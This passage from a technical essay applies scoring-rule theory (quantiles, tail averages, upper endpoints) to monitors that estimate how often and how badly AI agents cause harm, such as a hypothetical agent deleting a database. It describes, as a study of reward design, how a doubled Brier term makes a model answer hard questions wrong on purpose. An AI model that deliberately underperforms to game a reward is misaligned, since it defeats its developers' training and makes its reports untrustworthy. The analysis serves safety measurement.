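### Heavier penalties for catastrophes

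A good objection is that the problem lies in the costs rather than in the use of the mean. If losing the database is worse than a thousand deleted folders, its cost should be higher than 10,000. At a cost of 10 million, the dangerous agent has a mean cost of 1,000, while the clumsy agent's is still 1. A cost function can encode any finite weight, and a developer whose costs express exactly how they would trade one outcome against another needs to consider only the mean.

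However, a developer who trains a model to predict average weighted harm has to choose the weights in advance, because nobody can extract them from the single number it produces. As with thresholds, it is safer to predict the rate of each kind of harm and apply the weights afterward. In policy optimization, the developer can't postpone the choice, because the weights shape the behavior itself.

Any finite weight also leaves a trade-off. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz, devised by Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. Answering has a positive expected reward exactly when the probability of being right exceeds $t$.

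If a correct answer is worth 1 and the penalty for failure is 1 million, answering improves the average score whenever the chance of failure is below about one in a million. If a correct answer is worth 100, the acceptable chance rises to about one in 10,000. A company that wants to keep catastrophes below one in a billion runs, whatever the benefit, needs a separate limit on the harm rate. An infinite penalty wouldn't help, because every agent with any chance of catastrophe would have the same infinite average penalty.

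A developer may also be tempted to leave the costs alone and multiply the loss on harmful examples. This elicits a different feature. Gneiting proves that a score multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ recovers the feature of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to $w(y)$ times its original probability. If harmful examples count $W$ times as much as harmless ones, the best report is no longer $p$ but

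$$\frac{Wp}{Wp + 1 - p}.$$

With $W = 1{,}000$ and a harm rate of one in 10,000, the monitor reports about 9%. Readers who don't know $W$ can't convert this back to the harm rate, and will think the agent is hundreds of times more dangerous than it is.

### What a monitor learns

A monitor has access to only part of what determines an output, perhaps the prompt and the first few words of the answer. *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts* (Fissler and Holzmann, 2022) defines the ideal forecast as the feature of the outcome's distribution given the available information. Two monitors with different information can therefore report different harm rates for the same run and both be right.

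In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor of this kind. They sampled 16 continuations after the first few tokens of an answer, had a judge model label each one safe or unsafe, and used the unsafe share as the target for log loss. With only 16 samples, a true risk of 1% produces a target of zero about 85% of the time. But log loss is linear in the target, so the monitor still minimizes its expected loss by reporting the average target, which is 1%.

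The monitor had a Brier score of 0.014 on answers from the model Qwen3-8B to prompts from one safety dataset, compared with 0.115 for the best of 13 alternatives. Part of that gap arises because many of the alternatives classify text rather than estimate what might come next.

For rare harms, the judge's errors are a bigger problem than sampling. The judge labeled 5.8% of safe responses unsafe on one evaluation set, and a monitor trained on its labels learns to predict how often the judge flags a response, not how often harm occurs. If the same error rate held in ordinary use, an agent that does harm in 0.01% of runs would appear to do harm in about 6% of them.

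Researchers often check such monitors for *calibration*. When a calibrated monitor reports a 10% chance of harm, harm occurs in 10% of those cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups reports into bins and averages the gap between the reported and observed rates. ECE is a weak test on its own because a monitor that reports the overall harm rate for every prompt has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

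Calibration also depends on the data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) evaluates models that predict whether a guardrail's decision is correct, using 13 datasets held out from training. The best expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.206, which means the predicted probability of a correct decision differed from the observed frequency by about 20 percentage points on average. The theorems concern only the distribution that generated the training data, so this result is consistent with them.

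### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers have recently used the same scores to make language models state how likely their own answers are to be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not do this. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so the reward trains the answer and not the probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from the reward. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

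$$a - (q-a)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. On HotpotQA, this training produced an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from training on correctness alone, but the model was still far from calibrated.

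The reward needs the correctness term because the model chooses the answer whose probability it reports. With only the Brier term, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is as high for a certainly wrong answer as for a certainly right one. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier score alone or on log loss alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. The model could, for example, answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

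Doubling the Brier term causes a subtler failure. The expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on hard questions. The Brier score is proper for prediction, but doubling it rewards failure on these questions because the model can influence the outcome. In a version of HotpotQA with some evidence removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for training on correctness alone.

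The format in which a model reports probabilities also matters. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score trains a model to choose the confidence token closest to the true probability. If the tokens are whole percentages, a model trained this way would report both a 0.4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk as 0%.

### Quantiles in reward models

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response, and developers use its predictions as the reward in policy optimization. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model with the pinball loss to predict several quantiles of the rating, and use the median as the reward. A response with a 10% chance of a terrible rating can therefore earn the same reward as one that is reliably good. They use the range between the quantiles only to reduce the influence of responses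 with uncertain ratings on training, not to lower the reward for those responses.

A lower quantile of the reward would be more cautious. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) applies this idea to models that estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, using quantile regression to get a deliberately low estimate. The developer still has to choose the quantile before training. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that models trained this way have a fixed set of quantiles and treat each one separately, so a developer who trained for the worst 5% has to train again if they later become concerned about the worst 0.1%.

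## The average severity of the worst outputs, and joint elicitation

The *tail average* is the mean severity of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs. Analysts in finance call it expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR). Unlike a quantile, it depends on how bad those outputs are. No score can recover it from a single report, but a score can if the forecaster also reports the quantile where the tail begins.

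### What the tail average measures

Let $q_u$ be the $u$-quantile of the cost. The tail average is the mean of the quantiles above level $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{TA}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_u\,du.$$

When the worst fraction ends in the middle of a block of equally bad outputs, this definition counts only as much of the block as is needed to fill the fraction. For the toy agent and $\alpha = 5\%$, the worst fraction consists of C and D, which make up 1% of runs, and enough of B to fill the remaining 4%. The tail average is $(0.10999 + 0.04 \times 1)/0.05 = 2.9998$.

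Conventions vary between papers. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) labels CVaR by the share of outputs it leaves out, so its CVaR at 0.95 is the tail average for $\alpha = 5\%$. Other authors measure profits, so the worst outcomes are the lowest values. All formulas below use costs.

The clumsy agent from the previous section does damage of 10 in 10% of its runs, and the dangerous agent does damage of 10,000 in 0.01% of its runs. Their tail averages depend heavily on $\alpha$.

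| Worst fraction $\alpha$ | Clumsy agent | Dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 |

The tail average equals the mean at $\alpha = 100\%$ and approaches the upper endpoint as $\alpha$ shrinks. All of the dangerous agent's tail averages rise in proportion to the value of the database, unlike its 0.95-quantile.

Quantiles have another flaw that the tail average avoids. Suppose that each of two independent agents has a 4% chance of doing damage of 100. The 0.95-quantile of each agent's damage is 0, but the chance that at least one of them does damage is 7.84%, so the 0.95-quantile of their total damage is 100. The tail average for $\alpha = 5\%$ is 80 for each agent and 103.2 for their total, less than the sum of 160. The tail average of a total never exceeds the sum of the tail averages, so a company that limits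 the tail average of each of its agents also limits the tail average of the total damage. Limits on quantiles don't guarantee this.

### Why no score recovers it alone

Let $\alpha = 1/2$, so that the tail average is the mean severity of the worst half of outputs. One agent's outputs all have severity 1, so its tail average is 1. Another agent's outputs have severity 2 with probability $1/4$ and severity 0 otherwise. Its worst half consists of all the 2s and an equal share of 0s, so its tail average is also 1.

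Now let a router choose between them with a fair coin. The combined system has a cost of 2 with probability $1/8$, a cost of 1 with probability $1/2$ and a cost of 0 with probability $3/8$. Its worst half contains all the 2s and, for the remaining $3/8$, only 1s:

$$\frac{\tfrac18 \times 2 + \tfrac38 \times 1}{\tfrac12} = 1.25.$$

In the mixture's tail, 1s from the first agent have replaced the 0s that kept the second agent's tail average down. Both agents' distributions have a tail average of 1, but their mixture does not, so the level sets of the tail average are not convex. By Osband's condition, the tail average is therefore not elicitable.

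Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, credits this negative result to Gneiting and notes that the failure of convexity already appears in a 2006 paper by Weber. She extends the result to every weighted average of tail averages at different levels, except the mean itself. A developer who combines the mean and the average of the worst 1% into one number, with equal weight, therefore faces the same problem.

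Ziegel also asks whether another risk measure could replace the tail average. She considers *coherent* measures. A measure is coherent if the risk of a total is never greater than the sum of the separate risks, the risk never falls when every cost rises, and multiplying every cost by a positive constant or adding a fixed amount to it changes the risk in the same way. The only elicitable measures of this kind are expectiles, so they deserve more attention than they usually receive, even though they are hard to explain.

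### The tail average as a minimum

The way around the problem starts with a formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev made popular in finance. Write $(y-a)_+$ for the amount by which the cost $y$ exceeds $a$, or 0 if it does not, and define

$$g(a) = a + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)_+]}{\alpha}.$$

The tail average is the smallest value of $g$, and $g$ takes this value when $a$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile.

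To see why, suppose that the costs have a density. Raising $a$ slightly reduces the excess $(Y-a)_+$ only for outputs whose cost is above $a$, so

$$g'(a) = 1 - \frac{P(Y > a)}{\alpha}.$$

The slope is negative while more than a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs lies above $a$, and positive when a smaller fraction does. The minimum is therefore at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile $q$, where exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs lies above $q$. At this point, $\mathbb{E}[(Y-q)_+]/\alpha$ is the average excess over $q$ among the worst outputs, and adding $q$ gives their average cost.

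The formula also holds for discrete costs. For the toy agent with $\alpha = 5\%$, $g$ is 3.9998 at $a=0$, 2.9998 at $a=1$ and 3.7998 at $a=2$. The minimum is at $a=1$, the 0.95-quantile, and its value equals the tail average from the direct calculation.

The function $g$ is the pinball loss in another form. For $\tau = 1-\alpha$, dividing the pinball loss by $\alpha$ and adding $y$ gives $a + (y-a)_+/\alpha$. The tail average is therefore the mean cost plus $1/\alpha$ times the lowest expected pinball loss. Writing the tail average as a minimum also explains why convexity fails. For any fixed $a$, $g(a)$ is linear in the distribution, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The tail average of a mixture of two agents is therefore never lower than the weighted average of their separate tail averages, and is usually higher.

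An analyst with a thousand severity scores from one agent can minimize the sample version of $g$, and the minimum value is the tail average. This does not work for a network that has to predict the tail average for each prompt but sees only one output per prompt. Minimizing $a + (y-a)_+/\alpha$ teaches the network the quantile for each prompt. The lowest average loss is the tail average averaged over all prompts, so it doesn't show which prompts have the dangerous tails.

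Giving the network a second output $r$, with a squared error that pulls $r$ toward $a + (y-a)_+/\alpha$, fails if the network minimizes the sum of the losses for both outputs. Once $r$ has adjusted, the remaining squared error is the variance of $(Y-a)_+$ divided by $\alpha^2$, which shrinks as $a$ rises because fewer outputs exceed a higher threshold. Training would therefore push the threshold above the true quantile to reduce this error.

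### A score for the quantile and the tail average together

The following score avoids this problem:

$$S(a, r, y) = e^{-r}\left(a + \frac{(y-a)_+}{\alpha} - r - 1\right).$$

Its expectation is $e^{-r}(g(a) - r - 1)$, with the partial derivatives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a} = e^{-r}\left(1 - \frac{P(Y>a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial r} = e^{-r}\,(r - g(a)).$$

The derivative in $a$ is zero at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, whatever $r$ is. The derivative in $r$ is zero at $r = g(a)$, which is the tail average when $a$ is the quantile.

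This point is also the global minimum, which zero derivatives alone do not establish. For a fixed $a$, the expected score falls until $r$ reaches $g(a)$ and rises afterward, so its minimum is $-e^{-g(a)}$. This value is lowest when $g(a)$ is lowest. The factor $e^{-r}$ therefore gives the forecaster an incentive to make $g(a)$ small, whereas the squared error alone gives it an incentive only to make $g(a)$ easy to predict.

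Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved the general result. The pair is elicitable for all distributions with a finite mean and a unique $(1-\alpha)$-quantile. Written in costs, their family of scores contains

$$H(r) + h(r)\left(a + \frac{(y-a)_+}{\alpha} - r\right),$$

where $h$ is any positive, strictly decreasing function and $H' = h$. One may add any consistent score for the quantile. Under further regularity conditions, every strictly consistent score for the pair has this general form. The exponential score is the case $h(r) = e^{-r}$.

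Statisticians already knew that the mean and the variance are elicitable as a pair, because the pair carries the same information as the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$, which are each elicitable separately. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that all jointly elicitable pairs arise from features that are elicitable on their own. The tail average and its quantile were a counterexample. Frongillo and Kash then extended the new construction to any feature that is the minimum of an expected score, and noted that Peter Grünwald had earlier used a version of it in work on data compression.

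The tail average is still unique when the quantile is not. For the toy agent and $\alpha = 1\%$, every $a$ between 1 and 10 is a 0.99-quantile, but $g(a)$ is 10.999 throughout that range, so the best $r$ is unique.

The proof matters because scores for several reports can fail in ways that checking the derivatives would miss. Fissler and Ziegel's original theorem covered scores that work only on a restricted set of possible reports, and its proof had a gap. *Supplement to "Erratum"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) gives a score that meets the original conditions but is inconsistent. When the cost is always 0, the correct pair of reports (0 and 0) scores $-2$, but a quantile of $-2$ and a tail average of 1.8 score about $-11.6$. The problem does not affect the result for the full set of sensible reports, those in which the tail average is at least as high as the quantile.

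### Choosing and using the score

The exponential score is easy to analyze but awkward for large costs. If the tail average is 1,000, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $e^{-r}$ to zero and the network stops learning. When the tail average is positive, a developer can use $h(r) = 1/r$ instead. Up to a constant, this gives

$$\log r + \frac{1}{r}\left(a + \frac{(y-a)_+}{\alpha}\right).$$

Measuring all costs in cents instead of dollars adds the same constant to every score here, so it cannot change which of two monitors ranks higher, although it can with the exponential score.

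A good score for the pair does not imply a good tail average. Suppose three monitors watch the toy agent with $\alpha = 5\%$, and an evaluator ranks them by the logarithmic score minus 1.

| Monitor | Quantile | Tail average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Wrong quantile | 2 | 3.00 | 1.37 |
| Wrong tail average | 1 | 4.00 | 1.14 |

The monitor with the wrong tail average scores better than the one with the right tail average, because the second monitor's quantile is poor. Brehmer concludes that, in general, joint elicitability allows comparisons only of joint estimates. An evaluator who cares only about the tail average must still collect a quantile from each monitor, and cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the quantile or the tail average.

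Training has the same weakness. If the network's quantile is stuck at 2, the tail average that scores best is $g(2) = 3.80$, and lowering the report from 3.80 to the true value of 3.00 makes the score worse. So the order sensitivity that Steinwart and colleagues proved for single reports fails here. Fissler and Ziegel point out that it must, because a score that was order-sensitive in each report separately would make the tail average elicitable on its own, which it is not.

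The resulting error at least has a known direction. Because $g$ is lowest at the true quantile, a wrong quantile can only make the best tail average report too high. For safety, this is the better direction in which to be wrong. The error is also small when the quantile is nearly right. If the costs have density $f$ near the true quantile $q$, it is approximately

$$g(a) - g(q) \approx \frac{f(q)}{2\alpha}\,(a-q)^2.$$

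For exponentially distributed costs with mean 1, $f(q)$ equals $\alpha$, so an error of 0.1 in the quantile raises the tail average by only about 0.005 at every level. A quantile that is 1 too low raises it by about 0.72.

A shortage of data is harder to deal with. Only outputs above the threshold can be used to estimate how bad the tail is, and for $\alpha = 1\%$ a thousand runs contain about ten of them. In 99.9% of samples of this size, the toy agent never deletes the database, and the estimated tail average is close to 10. If the deletion happens once, it is one of the ten worst runs, and the estimate jumps to about 1,009. The true value of 10.999 is the average of the estimates over many samples, but almost no single estimate matches it.

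### How many reports a feature needs

Two reports can recover the tail average, but other features may need a different number. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham first asked how many reports a feature needs in 2008. The *elicitation complexity* of a feature is the length of the shortest elicitable list of reports that determines the feature, subject to regularity conditions.

The variance has complexity two. A network can report the mean $r_1$ of the cost and the mean $r_2$ of its square, both trained with squared error, and the variance is $r_2 - r_1^2$. For the toy agent this is $101.0899 - 0.0400 = 101.0499$, almost all of it from the database. If the reports are imperfect, the computed variance can be negative. For example, a reported mean of 3 and mean square of 8 give a variance of $-1$. Frongillo and Kash's construction also works here, because the variance is the lowest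 expected value of $(Y-a)^2$ over all $a$. Replacing $a + (y-a)_+/\alpha$ with $(y-a)^2$ in the exponential score recovers the mean and the variance directly, and the network can restrict the variance to positive values.

The variance cannot be elicited on its own, because any elicitable report that determines the variance must also determine the mean. Suppose two agents had the same such report but different means. They would have the same variance, and an even mixture of them would have a larger one. But an elicitable report has convex level sets, so the mixture would also have the same report and hence the same variance, which is a contradiction.

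Frongillo and Kash apply this argument to the minimum of any expected score. A report that determines the tail average must also determine the quantile, so under their conditions the tail average has complexity two as well. Fissler and Ziegel's theorem also covers weighted averages of tail averages. For example, a weighted average of the tail averages for the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% needs at most three reports: the combined number and the two quantiles.

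Without regularity conditions, every feature would have complexity one, so complexity could not distinguish between features. A distribution of costs is determined by a countable list of numbers, and one real number has enough digits to store the entire list. To store two harm rates, for example, one can alternate their digits, so that 0.4999 and 0.2000 become 0.42909090. An analyst could elicit this single code, decode it and compute any feature. The code would be useless for training, because a small change in a rate can make it jump, and a network would have to reproduce such jumps everywhere. If the first rate rises from 0.4999 to 0.5000, the code jumps to 0.52.

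Frongillo and Kash rule out these codes by requiring the reports to be identifiable, with as many identification equations as there are reports. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana, 2026) instead uses a *Lipschitz* condition, under which a change in the distribution can change the report by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The paper covers multiple-choice features whose answers form a sequence, where the boundaries between neighboring answers are flat and stay a positive distance apart. One smooth report is enough to determine such a feature. For example, if thresholds for a single harm rate determine a verdict of low, medium or high risk, the harm rate can be the smooth report.

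The number of reports needed also depends on the restrictions placed on them. Frongillo and Kash allow any calculation after training, so the square of the mean has complexity one, because anyone can square a reported mean. Fissler and Ziegel require the feature itself to be one of the reports, so the square of the mean needs two. Lambert and his coauthors required each report to be elicitable separately, which excludes the pair of quantile and tail average.

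Finocchiaro and colleagues note that the number of bins needed to check calibration grows exponentially with the number of reports. With ten bins per report, an evaluator needs 100 bins for the quantile and the tail average, and 1,000 for three reports. If an agent has only $n$ possible outputs, $n-1$ reports always suffice, since they can specify the whole distribution. That bound is 3 for the toy agent and astronomically large for a model that writes text. Some features of continuous quantities, including the mode, have infinite complexity.

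### Conditional elicitability

A forecaster can also learn the tail average in two steps. Once it knows the quantile $q$, the tail average is the mean of $q + (Y-q)_+/\alpha$, which squared error elicits. Statisticians call a feature *conditionally elicitable* if it is elicitable among distributions that agree on some other elicitable features. The variance is conditionally elicitable given the mean, and the tail average given the quantile.

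A developer can use this by training one network for the quantile with the pinball loss, freezing it, and then training a second network with squared error. Freezing the first network prevents the second loss from pushing up the threshold, as in the failed repair above. The procedure is simple and avoids exponentials, but it provides no common score for comparing monitors with different quantiles, because each monitor's second network has a different target. Fissler and Ziegel left open whether every feature that is conditionally elicitable and identifiable is also part of a jointly elicitable list.

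Coache and colleagues apply these ideas to critics in reinforcement learning. A critic that estimates a tail average must do so for every situation the agent meets. Earlier methods simulated many continuations from each one, which is slow in a simulator and often impossible outside one. Coache and colleagues instead train neural networks with strictly consistent scores, so the critic can learn from ordinary complete runs. They prove that large enough networks can approximate the required values to any accuracy, and test the method on trading problems.

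But their critic does not estimate the tail average of the total cost. In an example with $\alpha = 10\%$, the plan with the lowest tail average is to move up and then down. It has a 1% chance of costing 2, and the rest of its worst tenth costs $-1$ (a gain), so its tail average is $-0.7$. But if the agent reaches the state where a cost of 2 is a serious possibility, the tail average from there is 2 for moving down and 0 for moving up, so an agent that recalculates will abandon the plan and move up.

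To avoid such reversals, Coache and colleagues apply the tail average one step at a time, to the next cost plus the risk of everything after it. This nested quantity is a different feature from the tail average of the total cost, and optimizing them can lead to different behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) extends the method to combinations of several tail averages. It also protects against errors in the simulator by assuming the worst distribution within a set distance of the simulated one. Both papers use the critic's estimates to change the policy, a separate problem that researchers have also studied for language models.

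### Scores that use several outputs

Extra outputs, like extra reports, are a way to recover a feature that fails alone. The variance, for example, needs only one report if the score compares it with half the squared difference between two outputs from the same prompt. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* studies this trade-off between reports and outputs. The probability that an agent gives the same output twice is $\sum_o p(o)^2$, about 0.818 for the toy agent. With one output per score, recovering this number takes as many reports as recovering the whole distribution, three for the toy agent. With two outputs per score, one report is enough, because squared error can compare it with a variable that is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. For the fourth central moment, a measure of how extreme the deviations from the mean are, four reports are enough with one output per score. With two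 outputs with values $y_1$ and $y_2$, two reports are enough, the means of $(y_1-y_2)^2$ and $(y_1-y_2)^4$. With four outputs, one report is enough.

The outputs must come from the same distribution. If a developer pairs outputs from two prompts with mean costs $m_1$ and $m_2$, the variance score gives the average of the two variances plus $(m_1-m_2)^2/2$. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) notes that the usual analysis of learning seems to require several independent outcomes at each input, which ordinary datasets rarely contain.

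Pairing similar inputs can still be a good approximation. In a simulation, *Multi-Observation Elicitation* generated data whose mean followed a wave while the variance stayed constant. It compared a linear model of the variance, trained on pairs of neighboring inputs, with linear models of the mean and the mean square. Given enough data, the paired method was much more accurate, because a linear model could fit the constant variance but not the mean or the mean square. Similarly, the average of a language model's costs could depend on the prompt in a complicated way while their spread does not.

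The tail average cannot be identified without also reporting the quantile, whatever fixed number of outputs each score uses. With $m$ outputs per score, the expected value of an identification function is a polynomial of degree at most $m$ in the probabilities, so each level set has to be the zero set of such a polynomial. With costs of 0, 1 and 2 and $\alpha = 1/2$, as before, the distributions with a tail average of 1.25 form two line segments that meet at a corner. A polynomial that is zero along a segment is zero along the whole line through it, and that line passes through distributions with other tail averages, so the polynomial's zero set cannot be the level set.

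A developer who can rerun an agent could instead use the expected cost of the worst of $m$ runs, which is a slightly different feature. Squared error against the highest of the $m$ observed costs elicits this feature with one report. For $m = 100$, the feature is about 10 for the clumsy agent and 99.5 for the dangerous one, close to their tail averages of 10 and 100 for the worst 1%. Each training example then takes 100 runs, and about 99% of the dangerous agent's examples still show no damage.

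## Worst-case behavior

As the worst fraction shrinks to zero, the tail average approaches the upper endpoint. The tail average needs one extra report, but no finite number of extra reports is enough for the upper endpoint when the costs have no known ceiling.

"Worst case" can also refer to prompts. The worst output is the most harmful thing a system could produce, while the worst prompt is the one on which the system does worst on average. Suppose an agent handles two kinds of requests:

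| Request | Damage | Mean cost | Upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a shared folder | 10 in 20% of runs | 2 | 10 |
| Free up space on a server | 10,000 in 0.01% of runs | 1 | 10,000 |

The folder request has the highest mean loss of any prompt, but the worst single output occurs on the server request. A developer who trains only on the prompt with the highest mean loss would leave the server's database at risk.

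### The upper endpoint as a max-functional

With $F(x)$ again the probability that the cost is at most $x$, the upper endpoint is

$$M(F) = \sup\{x : F(x) < 1\}.$$

Suppose a router sends a share $w$ of requests to an agent with distribution $F_1$ and the rest to an agent with distribution $F_0$. The combined system can exceed a cost of $x$ exactly when at least one of the agents can. For every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, therefore,

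$$M\big((1-w)F_0 + wF_1\big) = \max\big(M(F_0), M(F_1)\big).$$

Brehmer and Strokorb call any feature with this property a *max-functional*. Max-functionals have convex level sets, so they pass Osband's test. But unless a max-functional is constant, its value can jump when one distribution is mixed with another, so no score elicits it.

Some measures of tail heaviness are also max-functionals. If the probability of a cost above $x$ shrinks roughly like $x^{-a}$, a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. In a mixture of two agents with $a = 3$ and $a = 1.5$, the second agent accounts for nearly all sufficiently large costs, even if it handles only 1% of requests, so the mixture also has $a = 1.5$. The obstacle to learning the upper endpoint therefore applies to learning $a$ as well.

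### Why extra reports do not help

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a max-functional has infinite elicitation complexity under certain conditions. The class of distributions must be convex, and no distribution in it must have the highest value of the feature. The upper endpoint, for example, meets the second condition when damage has no known ceiling. Each report must be elicitable on its own and must change continuously as the mix of two agents changes. The possible lists of $k$ reports must also fill some region of $k$-dimensional space.

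To see why, suppose a list of $k$ reports does determine the upper endpoint, and pick a small box of possible lists. Choose two agents whose reports differ only in the first entry, which is at the low end of the box for one agent and at the high end for the other. As a router shifts requests from one agent to the other, the first report passes through every value in between. The other reports stay fixed because they have convex level sets. The endpoint also stays fixed, since it is always the higher of the two agents' endpoints. The first report therefore has no effect on the endpoint inside the box. The same argument applies to every other report, so the endpoint has a single value $C$ throughout the box.

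Now take an agent inside the box and let any other agent in the class handle a tiny share of its requests. The mixture's reports barely differ from the first agent's, so they stay in the box and the mixture's endpoint is still $C$. The mixture's endpoint is also at least as high as the second agent's, so no agent in the class can have an endpoint above $C$. This contradicts the assumption that the class has no highest endpoint.

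This theorem does not apply to the toy agent, because the agent's costs cannot exceed 10,000. Three harm rates, with thresholds of 0, 1 and 10, determine its upper endpoint. But the endpoint depends on whether the third rate is exactly zero, and no realistic amount of testing can distinguish a rate of $10^{-12}$ from zero. Brehmer and Strokorb also prove a version for bounded costs. If the possible lists of reports form an open set, which rules out boundary values such as an exact zero, every non-constant max-functional has infinite complexity.

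The tail average becomes elicitable once the forecaster knows the quantile. By contrast, Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a max-functional with infinite complexity is neither conditionally elicitable given a list of reports of the kind described above nor jointly elicitable with such a list.

Their complexity theorem requires each report to be elicitable separately, so it does not cover a list that includes the tail average. They expect that more technical arguments could relax this condition. For the quantile and the tail average, an example shows that the pair does not help:

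| Cost | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 6% | 0 | 4% | 0 |
| Second agent | 90% | 6% | 2% | 0 | 2% |

Both agents, and every mixture of them, have a 0.95-quantile of 5 and a tail average of 17 for $\alpha = 5\%$, but the endpoint rises from 20 to 30 once the second agent receives any requests. The endpoint is therefore still not elicitable among distributions that share these two reports. The general proof follows the same pattern. If an elicitable list does not determine the endpoint, some two distributions have the same list but different endpoints, and all their mixtures have that list too.

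### Language models can produce every string

For language models, the upper endpoint has a more basic problem. At each step a model computes a number $s(v)$ for every token $v$, which engineers call a logit, and usually converts these numbers into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/T)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/T)}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite completion that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability too.

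Softmax over finite logits gives every string within the length limit a nonzero probability, including the most harmful one. Training changes the logits but leaves them finite, so a carefully trained model is no safer than one with random parameters when measured by its worst possible output.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) explains why softmax never gives a token zero probability. Softmax maximizes the expected logit plus $T$ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy rises so steeply near zero probability that moving a little probability to an unused token always increases this sum.

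Other sampling rules do produce zeros. Top-K sampling keeps only the $K$ tokens with the highest logits, and top-P sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $P$. Sparsemax replaces the entropy with a quadratic penalty, which gives a probability of exactly zero to every token whose logit is below some threshold. For three tokens with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the rules give these probabilities:

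| Sampling rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $T = 1$ | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Top-K, $K = 2$ | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-P, $P = 0.9$ | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, penalty weight 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

With these rules, training can change the upper endpoint by pushing a token below the cutoff. But truncation removes improbable tokens, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose a harmful string has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it. The whole string has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$, but top-P sampling with $P = 0.9$ removes none of its tokens. Limiting what an agent's outputs can do, for example by denying it permission to delete backups, lowers its upper endpoint more reliably.

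Training can change which outputs turn up in practice. Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible to a model only if the model solves it with a probability above some positive $\varepsilon$. They study correct answers, but the same distinction applies to harmful ones. On hard graph-coloring problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per problem, both solved all of them. On a task about counting legs, the original model solved 40% of problems within 1,024 attempts and the trained model solved 30%, although the trained model did better on the first attempt.

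### Harms with a minimum probability

A developer could therefore replace the upper endpoint with a feature that ignores sufficiently unlikely outputs. Suppose the developer knows that the worst harm, if possible, has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Every quantile at a level above $1 - \varepsilon$ then equals the upper endpoint, because less harmful outputs make up at most $1 - \varepsilon$ of all outputs. The pinball loss elicits such a quantile. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the toy agent's quantile at level 0.9999995 is 10,000, but it would be 10 if the agent could never delete the database.

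This does not contradict the theorems, because distributions whose worst harm has at least a minimum probability do not form a convex class. If a router sends 10% of requests to the toy agent and the rest to a version that never deletes the database, the probability of a deletion falls to one in 10 million. The quantile then drops to 10, even though a deletion is still possible.

A model that samples from a full softmax has no natural minimum probability, so the quantile is the cost that it exceeds in at most one run in two million. Many developers would be satisfied with a limit on that cost, but the quantile is hard to learn. The pinball loss at this level penalizes a report that is too low about two million times as heavily as one that is too high, so training depends on very rare and very large corrections.

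### Exponential cost

Another approximation gives costly outputs exponentially more weight. For a positive number $\lambda$, the *exponential cost* is

$$R_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Y}\big].$$

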